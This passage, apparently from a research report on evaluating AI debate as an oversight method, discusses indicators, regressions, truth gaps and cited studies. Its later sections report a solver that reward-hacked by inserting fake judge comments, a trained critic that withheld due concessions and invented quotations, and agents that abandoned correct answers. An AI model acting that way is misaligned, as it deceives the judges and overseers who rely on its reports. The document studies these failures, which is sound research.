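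| Responsiveness | 0.69–0.73 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Balance | 0.66–0.73 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Even influence | 0.70–0.76 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.50–0.55 |
| All four process measures | 0.72–0.75 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.52–0.57 |

The combined process measures agreed with people 70% to 75% of the time, against 56% to 63% for the model judge. Encouragingly, length did not predict people's choices, so the annotators weren't just choosing the longer discussion. With 60 pairs, though, an agreement rate of 74% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so small differences between rows mean little.

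A bigger problem is that the annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, so measures designed around the first three were bound to have an advantage. Pitre and colleagues don't say whether the model judge received the same criteria. If it didn't, some of its disadvantage comes from its instructions.

The annotators applied the ordinary meanings of these words and never saw the formulas, so the formulas do capture something people recognise under those names. The study doesn't show that people would care about it without being told to.

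An evaluator testing the three indicators can avoid this problem by asking one group of raters only which side argued better, without giving them criteria. A separate group can rate how well each side answered the other and used evidence. If the answer rate matches the second group's ratings but not the first group's choices, it measures how well each side answered the other but has little to do with what people regard as good argument.

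Some of the pairs should be of similar length, and the raters should say in advance which side of the motion they favour. Consistent results alone are not a good reason to replace the raters with a model. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, repeated runs gave different labels in fewer than 7.75% of cases, but the best agreement with people was only moderate.

### Correctness in the Diagnostic Study

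Pitre and colleagues used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro for the last column of the table, which gives Spearman correlations. Like Kendall's tau, these compare rankings. The average of the process measures had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.57, well above the model judge's 0.35 to 0.39.

The difference was clearest when most agents started with a wrong answer. Groups with high process scores reached the right answer in 74% of these cases, compared with 40% for groups with low scores. The number of cases isn't given. If there were 20 cases at each score level, the true difference could plausibly be from 5 to 63 percentage points.

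Part of the recovery result follows from the formulas. When most agents are wrong, at least one usually has to switch for the group to recover, and switching raises engagement. The reasoning scores may also have strengthened the correlation, because a judge that can identify the correct answer may give higher marks to arguments for it. Recalculating the measures with every reasoning score set to 1 would show how much of the correlation comes from the judge's scores.

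Movement can't explain all the results, however. Accuracy rose as the process measures went from low to moderate, but for several of them it then levelled off or fell. This is hard to attribute to how the researchers built the measures. A plausible explanation is that, on multiple-choice questions, responsiveness means switching to an answer with more support among the other agents, whether or not it is right.

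*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree instead of challenging mistakes. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), overly agreeable agents stopped disagreeing before they had found the right answer, and their accuracy fell below that of a single agent. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) likewise found that debate among identical agents often did worse than one model working alone. An evaluator therefore shouldn't train or select models for the highest possible engagement or responsiveness.

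### How far these results carry over

The agents in the Diagnostic Study were told to stay true to a role while working towards a shared position, so moving towards the group was a reasonable sign of success. In a debate with assigned sides, both formulas would give zero to two excellent debaters who never change sides. The testing procedure can still be used in such debates even though these scores can't, because planted faults and blind comparisons work for any indicator.

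GPT-4o scored highest on engagement and balance, and the much smaller Qwen model came last on every measure, but this ranking is only of historical interest because the models were already old when the study came out in 2026. The warning about measures that fall by definition applies to any model, because it concerns the formulas.

The scores also varied with the make-up and size of the group. Mixed groups had a balance score of 0.20, compared with 0.12 for groups of copies of one model, but their outcomes were less stable. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the score for even influence from 0.66 to 0.84 and lowered responsiveness from 0.17 to 0.13. Differences in these scores between a three-agent discussion and a seven-agent one would therefore partly reflect group size.

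### Which qualities go with winning

Debate results can test the indicators without asking people about engagement. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo and colleagues had five raters judge each of 100 six-turn debates. Each rater picked a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. Llama 3.1 405B's win rate was 51.2%, which is what 256 of the 500 individual judgments would give. With only 100 debates, that rate is indistinguishable from an even contest.

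The model nevertheless came sixth out of 21 debaters on average performance score, ahead of 15 of the 20 humans, possibly because its advantage in presentation raised its scores more than it influenced verdicts. But an evaluator can't tell from averages over all the debates which dimensions predicted winning. That requires comparing the two sides' scores within each debate.

Even then, the same raters would supply both the scores and the verdicts. A rater who has decided that one side won may score it higher on everything. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own views on the motion also tended to move towards the side they picked, whether that side was the model or a human. One remedy is to use three raters' scores to predict the verdicts of the other two.

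*LLM-Empowered Debate Outcome Prediction* gives more direct evidence from human team debates in Chinese. The researchers rated arguments on three qualities and used the ratings to predict the winning team. Support is how well an argument justifies the speaker's position, response is how well it deals with the other side, and language is its style. These are the average accuracies of four prediction methods:

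| Qualities used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Support | 51.1% |
| Response | 59.8% |
| Language | 63.7% |
| Support and response | 56.1% |
| Support and language | 62.0% |
| Response and language | 66.0% |
| All three | 64.8% |

Language was the best single predictor of the winner, and adding response improved accuracy a little. Support alone was about as accurate as guessing, and adding it to the other two slightly reduced accuracy. Judges may still value evidence highly, because support can't separate winners from losers if both teams support their arguments about equally well.

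Accuracy also varied widely around these averages, depending on the prediction method. It ranged from 41.2% to 60.5% for support alone and from 50.4% to 66.2% for response alone, so ranking the qualities by importance on this evidence would be unwise. The evidence does suggest that an evaluator should measure style as well, since an answer rate might predict wins only because fluent debaters also answer more points.

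### A regression with length, motion and side controlled

A regression estimates how strongly each indicator goes with winning when the other factors stay the same. For debates with two sides, a suitable model predicts the odds that the side arguing for the motion wins:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{for wins})}{P(\text{against wins})} = \beta_0 + u_m + \beta_1 \Delta C + \beta_2 \Delta R + \beta_3 \Delta E + \beta_4 \Delta L$$

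Each $\Delta$ is the value for the "for" side minus the value for the "against" side:

- $C$ is the share of the opponent's points that the debater conceded when it should have and didn't concede when it shouldn't have. The raw concession rate won't do, because it has no good direction.
- $R$ is the answer rate.
- $E$ is the evidence support rate.
- $L$ is the logarithm of the number of words.

The constant $\beta_0$ is the general advantage of arguing for a motion, and $u_m$ is the extra advantage on motion $m$.

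Suppose the estimate of $\beta_2$ is 2. In an otherwise even debate, a lead of 0.3 in answer rate adds 0.6 to the log odds, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. Now suppose the motion triples the odds of the "for" side, which adds about 1.10 to its log odds. If that side's answer rate is 0.3 lower than its opponent's, it will still win about 62% of the time. If the model had no motion term, a few debates like this would make answering points look harmful.

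Length is harder to control for. Answering more points usually takes more words, so holding length constant may hide some of the benefit of answering. The evaluator should report the regression with and without length. If the coefficient on the answer rate falls to zero once length is included, the answer rate adds nothing to word count as a predictor of wins.

A strong model may answer more points and also win for unrelated reasons. To account for this, the evaluator can add a strength term for each model, as in a Bradley-Terry ranking, and test whether the same model wins more often when it answers more points. The evaluator may also need a term for the order in which the judge reads the speeches. Liu, Liu and He found in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consistently favoured the second response they read.

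*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a similar regression for attitudes. It controlled for the participant's earlier attitude, the issue and the number of earlier conversations, and it gave every persuader and every participant a separate baseline. When the model included both the number of checkable claims and the number of words, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 conditions, the number of all checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. A measure can therefore predict success better when it ignores whether the evidence is true.

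The same study shows why a strong association may not be causal. AI coaching led elite debaters to make 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The increase may have been too small to matter, since AI still made many more claims, but it isn't safe to assume that raising an indicator will raise the result it predicts.

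### Splitting the sample by motion

A regression nearly always fits the debates used to estimate it better than it fits new ones. The evaluator therefore has to set some debates aside and predict their results, and choosing those debates at random isn't enough.

In a hypothetical set of 40 motions with ten debates on each, the "for" side always wins on half the motions and always loses on the other half, and the indicators are pure noise. If the evaluator sets aside a random fifth of the debates for testing, nearly every motion will also appear in the debates used for estimation. The regression can then learn which side wins each motion and predict almost every result correctly, although the indicators contribute nothing. If the evaluator sets aside whole motions instead, accuracy will drop to about 50%.

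Leaving out $u_m$ doesn't solve the problem, because debates on the same motion tend to share arguments and sources, so the indicators can still reveal the motion. For example, a motion with many easily checked statistics may have high evidence support rates on one side in every debate.

With 40 motions, the evaluator can hold out eight at a time and estimate the regression on the other 32, doing this five times so that each motion is held out once. Because $u_m$ is unknown for a held-out motion, the prediction uses 0. The evaluator predicts the same debates once from length and side alone and once with the indicators added, and any improvement is the indicators' contribution.

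The margin of error should also reflect the number of motions. Ten debates about banning cars provide less information than ten debates on different subjects, so the evaluator should resample whole motions when estimating uncertainty, keeping return debates with the sides swapped in the same group as the originals.

An indicator that fails this test might still measure good argument, because judges can respond to rhetoric unrelated to the quality of the case. A failure is therefore a reason to check what the judges rewarded before discarding the indicator.

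### Weighting a combined score

It is tempting to combine the indicators into one number, but the choice of weights can decide who comes out ahead. Debater X has an answer rate of 0.8 and an evidence support rate of 0.4, while Y has 0.5 and 0.8:

| Weight on answers | Weight on evidence | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

X scores higher when answers get more than about 57% of the weight. The evaluator can't determine from the transcripts whether 50% or 60% is the right weight.

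Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how the rates are scaled. Suppose the standard deviation across all debaters is 0.1 for the answer rate and 0.2 for the evidence support rate. If the evaluator divides each rate by its standard deviation before averaging, X's lead of 0.3 on answers becomes 3 and Y's lead of 0.4 on evidence becomes 2, so X wins instead of Y.

Averaging more measures doesn't reliably improve agreement with human preferences. In the Diagnostic Study, even influence alone agreed with human preferences on city planning slightly more often than the average of all four measures did, both for GPT-4o (0.76 against 0.75) and for the mixed groups (0.74 against 0.73).

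Taking the weights for combining the indicators from a regression on debate results gives them a basis in data, but the combined score then measures what that panel of judges rewarded, so it cannot be used to check whether they rewarded good argument. An evaluator who needs a single ranking should also publish the separate indicators and the range of weights over which each position in the ranking stays the same.

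## Checking whether the indicators favour correct answers

An indicator can match human ratings and predict who wins even if it is unrelated to which side is right. To test whether it favours correct answers, an evaluator needs questions with known answers. One debater defends the right answer and the other defends a plausible wrong one, while coders who don't know which answer is right count concessions, replies and sources. The two models then swap sides and debate the question again.

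The evaluator can use these debates to check whether the side with the right answer scores higher on each indicator and whether judges become more accurate after reading them.

### The gap between the true side and the false side

For any indicator, the truth gap is the average difference between the two sides:

$$\text{truth gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(I_q^{\text{true}} - I_q^{\text{false}}\right)$$

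Here $n$ is the number of questions, $I_q^{\text{true}}$ is the average score of the models when they defend the right answer to question $q$, and $I_q^{\text{false}}$ is their average score when they defend the wrong one. Suppose two models have these answer rates:

| | Defending the right answer | Defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Weak model | 0.55 | 0.50 |

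The truth gap is 0.05, while the gap between the models is 0.35, so in this example the answer rate reflects a debater's skill much more than whether its answer is correct. When the strong model defends the wrong answer, its answer rate is still higher, at 0.85 to the weak model's 0.55, and a judge who always backed the side with the higher rate would get the question wrong. If every debate matched these averages, that judge would be right half the time.

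In a debate between two copies of the strong model, the same judge would always be right, because 0.90 is higher than 0.85. The evaluator should therefore test equal and unequal pairs separately and report how often the higher-scoring side is right in each.

The answer rate is unlikely to have a large truth gap, because an invented rebuttal counts as much as a sound one. The evidence support rate is more likely to have one because misreported sources lower it, although a debater can still defend a wrong answer with selective quotations. The raw concession rate should have a negative gap if debaters are honest, since the side with the wrong answer has more to concede.

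The result also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. If they are absurd, almost any indicator will favour the correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues used difficult reading questions and gave the second debater the wrong answer that human annotators had found most tempting.

### Early results with hidden texts

The first studies measured judges' accuracy, not the truth gap, in debates about short stories that judges could see only through quotations. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. In the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges who answered with neither the story nor a debate were right 48% of the time if they were models and 60% if they were human. Debates between models raised these figures to 76% and 88%.

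In Khan and colleagues' study, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The consultancy result may be largely due to the model judge being too easily persuaded. It accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

Arnesen and colleagues had a similar problem with their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which sided with even an untrained consultant 72% of the time. They corrected this by fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts. They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by rewarding each speech according to the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training never used the right answers. Training consultants to win brought no such improvement.

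It isn't clear what made the debates more useful. The trained debaters quoted more from the stories, so the judge may simply have had more of the text to go on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage in this kind of study shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the quotations rather than from helping the judge check arguments.

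The 2024 training study compared debate with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for different answers without seeing each other's speeches and the judge reads both. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so refutation apparently contributed little. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of refutation, because the consultants had trained to win without an opponent and the debaters had trained to win against one. The study's 8-billion-parameter model may also have been bad at refutation.

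### Human and model judges with prior beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested judges who already had an opinion. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. In one pair, on supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement.

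About half the judges started with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028). In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from no change.

The human result is encouraging but less certain than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With a group that size, the 57.6% who were right afterwards has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the result isn't clearly better than guessing between two statements. The group also started below 50%, so some of the rise could be a return towards chance.

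Other results from the same study make it more likely that the benefit is real. In a separate condition, people read a debate alone and then discussed it in a group, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion. Pooling the two conditions gives an accuracy of 61.3%, which is more clearly above chance. Pooled judges who finished at least 75 out of 100 confident were right 74.0% of the time.

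Model judges showed no general gain. These are the results for six of them when the researchers didn't prompt them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

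Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. There was more room when the researchers prompted half the judges to hold a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did not change significantly.

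Using several judges helped people more than models. Combining human verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to favour the majority. In panels of three, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. An evaluator who uses a panel's verdict as a benchmark should therefore collect the votes before the judges talk to each other.

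These accuracy figures don't show what in the debates changed people's minds. The speeches would suit a truth-gap test because one side in every debate defends a true statement. The debaters weren't allowed to concede, so the concession rate would be useless here, but coders could compare how well each side answered the other and how many of its sources were real.

### What replies add for the judge

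Two studies of code and logic puzzles help separate the value of a first criticism from the value of the exchange that follows. In both, the judge could see the whole problem, and a program or answer key showed whether each solution was right.

The first study, by Elasky and Nakasako, had mostly negative results. They paired GPT-5-mini as debater with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. Debate led to less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally accurate verdicts in 4 and more accurate verdicts in 1. Judges that saw only the proposed solutions, without any speeches, generally did as well or better.

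The worst results came when two debaters each proposed a solution and both were wrong. On coding problems, the GPT-5-nano judge gave the right verdict in 11% of these debates, compared with 62% of the matching consultancies. Overall, it accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a two-solution debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw no speeches. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right. Both debaters could have a high answer rate in such an exchange while their replies made the judge less accurate.

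The judges in that study were small. The follow-up by Elasky and colleagues included stronger ones and used a different format, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic chooses whether to agree or disagree with it. The table shows how much better judges did after debate than after consultancy, measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong solutions.

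| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, debate mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions.

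These were the most capable pairings, which suggests a threshold below which debate doesn't help. The threshold can't depend only on whether the judge could solve the problem alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems and didn't. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions matched the results: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule.

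Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening did as well as judges who read the whole debate.

Answering the other side can still be useful despite this finding, because the critic reads the solution before giving its opening, which is therefore already a reply. In a flow table, a counterexample to the proposed code would count as an answer to the strongest part of the other side's case. The first reply gave judges nearly all of the benefit, and the replies to that reply added nothing they could use.

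An answer rate that pools all turns would hide the difference between first replies and later exchanges. In the invented debate about banning cars, B's objection that the city had also replaced its diesel buses gives the judge a reason to doubt the air report. Several more turns about the buses might raise both debaters' answer rates without giving the judge new information. The evaluator should report the two rates separately and expect the rate for first replies to be more closely related to accuracy.

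The result may not hold for subjects where a judge can't check the claims. A judge can test a counterexample to a program by working through the code, but has no similar way to test a claim about traffic. Without such a test, the debater's response might be the only sign that an objection is mistaken.

### Better presentation without better evidence

Judges can also move towards a side whose case hasn't improved. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, two models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story. One accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers took four debates and rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgment:

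- Anchoring: moving information so that it shapes the judge's first impression.
- Verbosity: making the speech longer and adding another supporting reason.
- Fallacies: using flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: using technical or legal language that adds no substance.

Each technique was applied to the true side in some versions and the false side in others, which gave 64 altered debates as well as the four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half the verdicts would win about 59% with the altered speeches.

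The estimated effects of single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. The study is evidence that presentation has an effect in general, but it doesn't show which technique is responsible.

Two choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so that side could not point out any fallacy the alteration introduced.

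When the verbose side gained an extra reason, its opponent's speeches stayed the same and so did not answer it, which would lower the opponent's answer rate. Jargon should not affect any of the three indicators, since it adds no points, replies, sources or concessions. It could therefore change judges' verdicts without changing any of the indicators.

People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so some or all of the difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order.

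In the most hopeful result for the evidence indicator, 242 participants explained their answers in writing, and those who focused on physical evidence chose the real culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Looking at evidence may have made people more accurate, or careful readers may have been more likely both to mention evidence and to get the answer right. An evaluator could test whether looking at evidence helps by asking randomly chosen judges to check each side's evidence before deciding. The finding is also about what judges paid attention to, so it doesn't show that the side defending the correct answer cited better evidence.

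### What a critic learns when it trains to win

The studies above, apart from Arnesen and colleagues', used debaters that were not specifically trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both roles in a debate about competition mathematics. A solver wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

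The comparison solver, trained without a critic, soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). For example, it inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge, and it did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

With a critic, solutions reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the right answers. As training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but collapsed without one. This stability is more useful in practice than the small gain of about 2 points, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

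The critic's arguments developed in ways that the three indicators should catch:

- Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even under a prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions. Since about three-quarters of the solutions were right by then, it must have been withholding most of the concessions that were due.
- Some of its objections were to steps that the solver really had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.
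- When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations.
- In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The main results depend on limits of up to 150 words.

Training therefore improved the solver's answers but made the critic a less honest debater. Accuracy alone would not reveal the change in the critic, and an evaluator who looked only at the critic's concessions and quotations might wrongly conclude that the training had failed. Kenton and colleagues also mention a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticisms.

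In this study, giving the solver a turn to rebut the critic kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate during training and led to better solutions, but it brought no advantage with the normal judge. The solver's rebuttals relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations. But a rebuttal turn may discourage false criticism, or direct a weak judge back to the mathematics, even if the rebuttal is poor. These results don't conflict with those of Elasky and colleagues, who tested rebuttals only with debaters that weren't learning from the verdicts.

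Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic based on the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when it had access to those answers during training, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Recognising an error and convincing a judge of it are evidently different skills, at least with this judge.

### When the indicator becomes the reward

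In the training experiments by Arnesen and Kenton and their colleagues, the reward came from the judge, and changes in concessions or quotations were side effects. If an evaluator rewards a model for the number of concessions or quotations, that directly encourages the model to raise the number in whatever way is easiest.

Suppose that a speech's score on an indicator, $S$, is the sum of the quality of its arguments, $Q$, and everything else that raises the count, $G$. If $Q$ and $G$ are independent and normally distributed, choosing speeches with higher scores improves average quality by

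$$\Delta Q = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_G^2}\,\Delta S$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the increase in the average score, and $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ are the variances of the two parts. If three-quarters of the variation comes from $G$, then raising the score by 0.20 improves quality by only 0.05. Training can improve quality by even less, because a model may discover ways of raising $G$ that hardly ever appeared in its earlier speeches. An indicator that measures quality fairly well can therefore become a bad measure once debaters try to raise it.

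Different rewards invite different shortcuts:

| Reward | Easy way to raise it | Measure that should reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Dismiss every point in one sentence | Share of answers that reach the top grade |
| Evidence support rate | Cite one safe source and leave other claims unsupported | Citation recall |
| Justified share of concessions | Concede one obvious point and refuse all others | Share of due concessions made |

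Training a model against a copy of itself creates another problem if each copy is rewarded for its own answer rate. Both copies can reach 100% by making one simple point each and answering the other's, and their debates would then contain almost no argument. Rewarding each copy for the difference between its rate and its opponent's removes that incentive, but then each copy gains by making more trivial points than the other can answer.

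Combining several indicators makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. A model could learn to make few claims, cite a reliable source for each, answer every objection briefly and concede one minor point. It would score well on all three indicators, but its case might still be too thin to help a judge.

### An experiment on rewarding each indicator

The direct way to find out whether rewarding an indicator produces better arguments is to train on one and measure everything else. The evaluator can do this in five steps:

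1. Take one starting model and make several copies. Train one copy on the answer rate, one on the evidence support rate, and one on the share of points that it correctly concedes or refuses to concede. Train another on the judge's verdict, and keep one untrained. Every trained copy should get the same amount of training and the same word limits.
2. Use questions with known answers, but don't include the answers in the reward. Set aside whole topics that none of the copies will see in training.
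3. After training, have each copy debate the unseen questions against a copy of itself and against the untrained model, defending the right and the wrong answer equally often.
4. Measure all three indicators with coders who played no part in the training, including people. If the coder that supplied the rewards also does the final count, it will miss any trick that the model learned to play on it.
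5. Ask fresh judges to decide which answer is right, and compare their accuracy across the copies. Calculate the truth gap for each indicator before and after training.

If training on the answer rate also raises the share of top-grade answers and makes judges more accurate, without lowering the evidence support rate, the reward has probably improved the arguments. If only the answer rate rises, the model has learned to raise the count. If all the indicators rise but judges become less accurate, the model has become better at defending both answers, and the improvement has helped the wrong side more.

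The evaluator needs roughly 2,000 independent verdicts for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 74%, about the size of the gain in Arnesen and colleagues' study. Using the same judges or questions in every condition would reduce that number. Training each copy several times from different random starting points would take more compute, but without it the evaluator can't tell the effect of a reward from chance variation in a single training run.

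A pilot could use selection instead of training, which takes fewer resources. The debater writes four versions of each speech, and a coder keeps the one that scores highest on the indicator. Elasky and Nakasako used this method with a reward score. In one set of logic debates, verdict accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On coding problems, selection sometimes favoured consultancy.

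If picking the speech with the best answer rate or evidence support rate makes judges no more accurate, there is little reason to train on that indicator. An improvement in accuracy would justify the full experiment but couldn't replace it, because choosing among four ordinary speeches optimises for the indicator much less strongly than thousands of training steps would.
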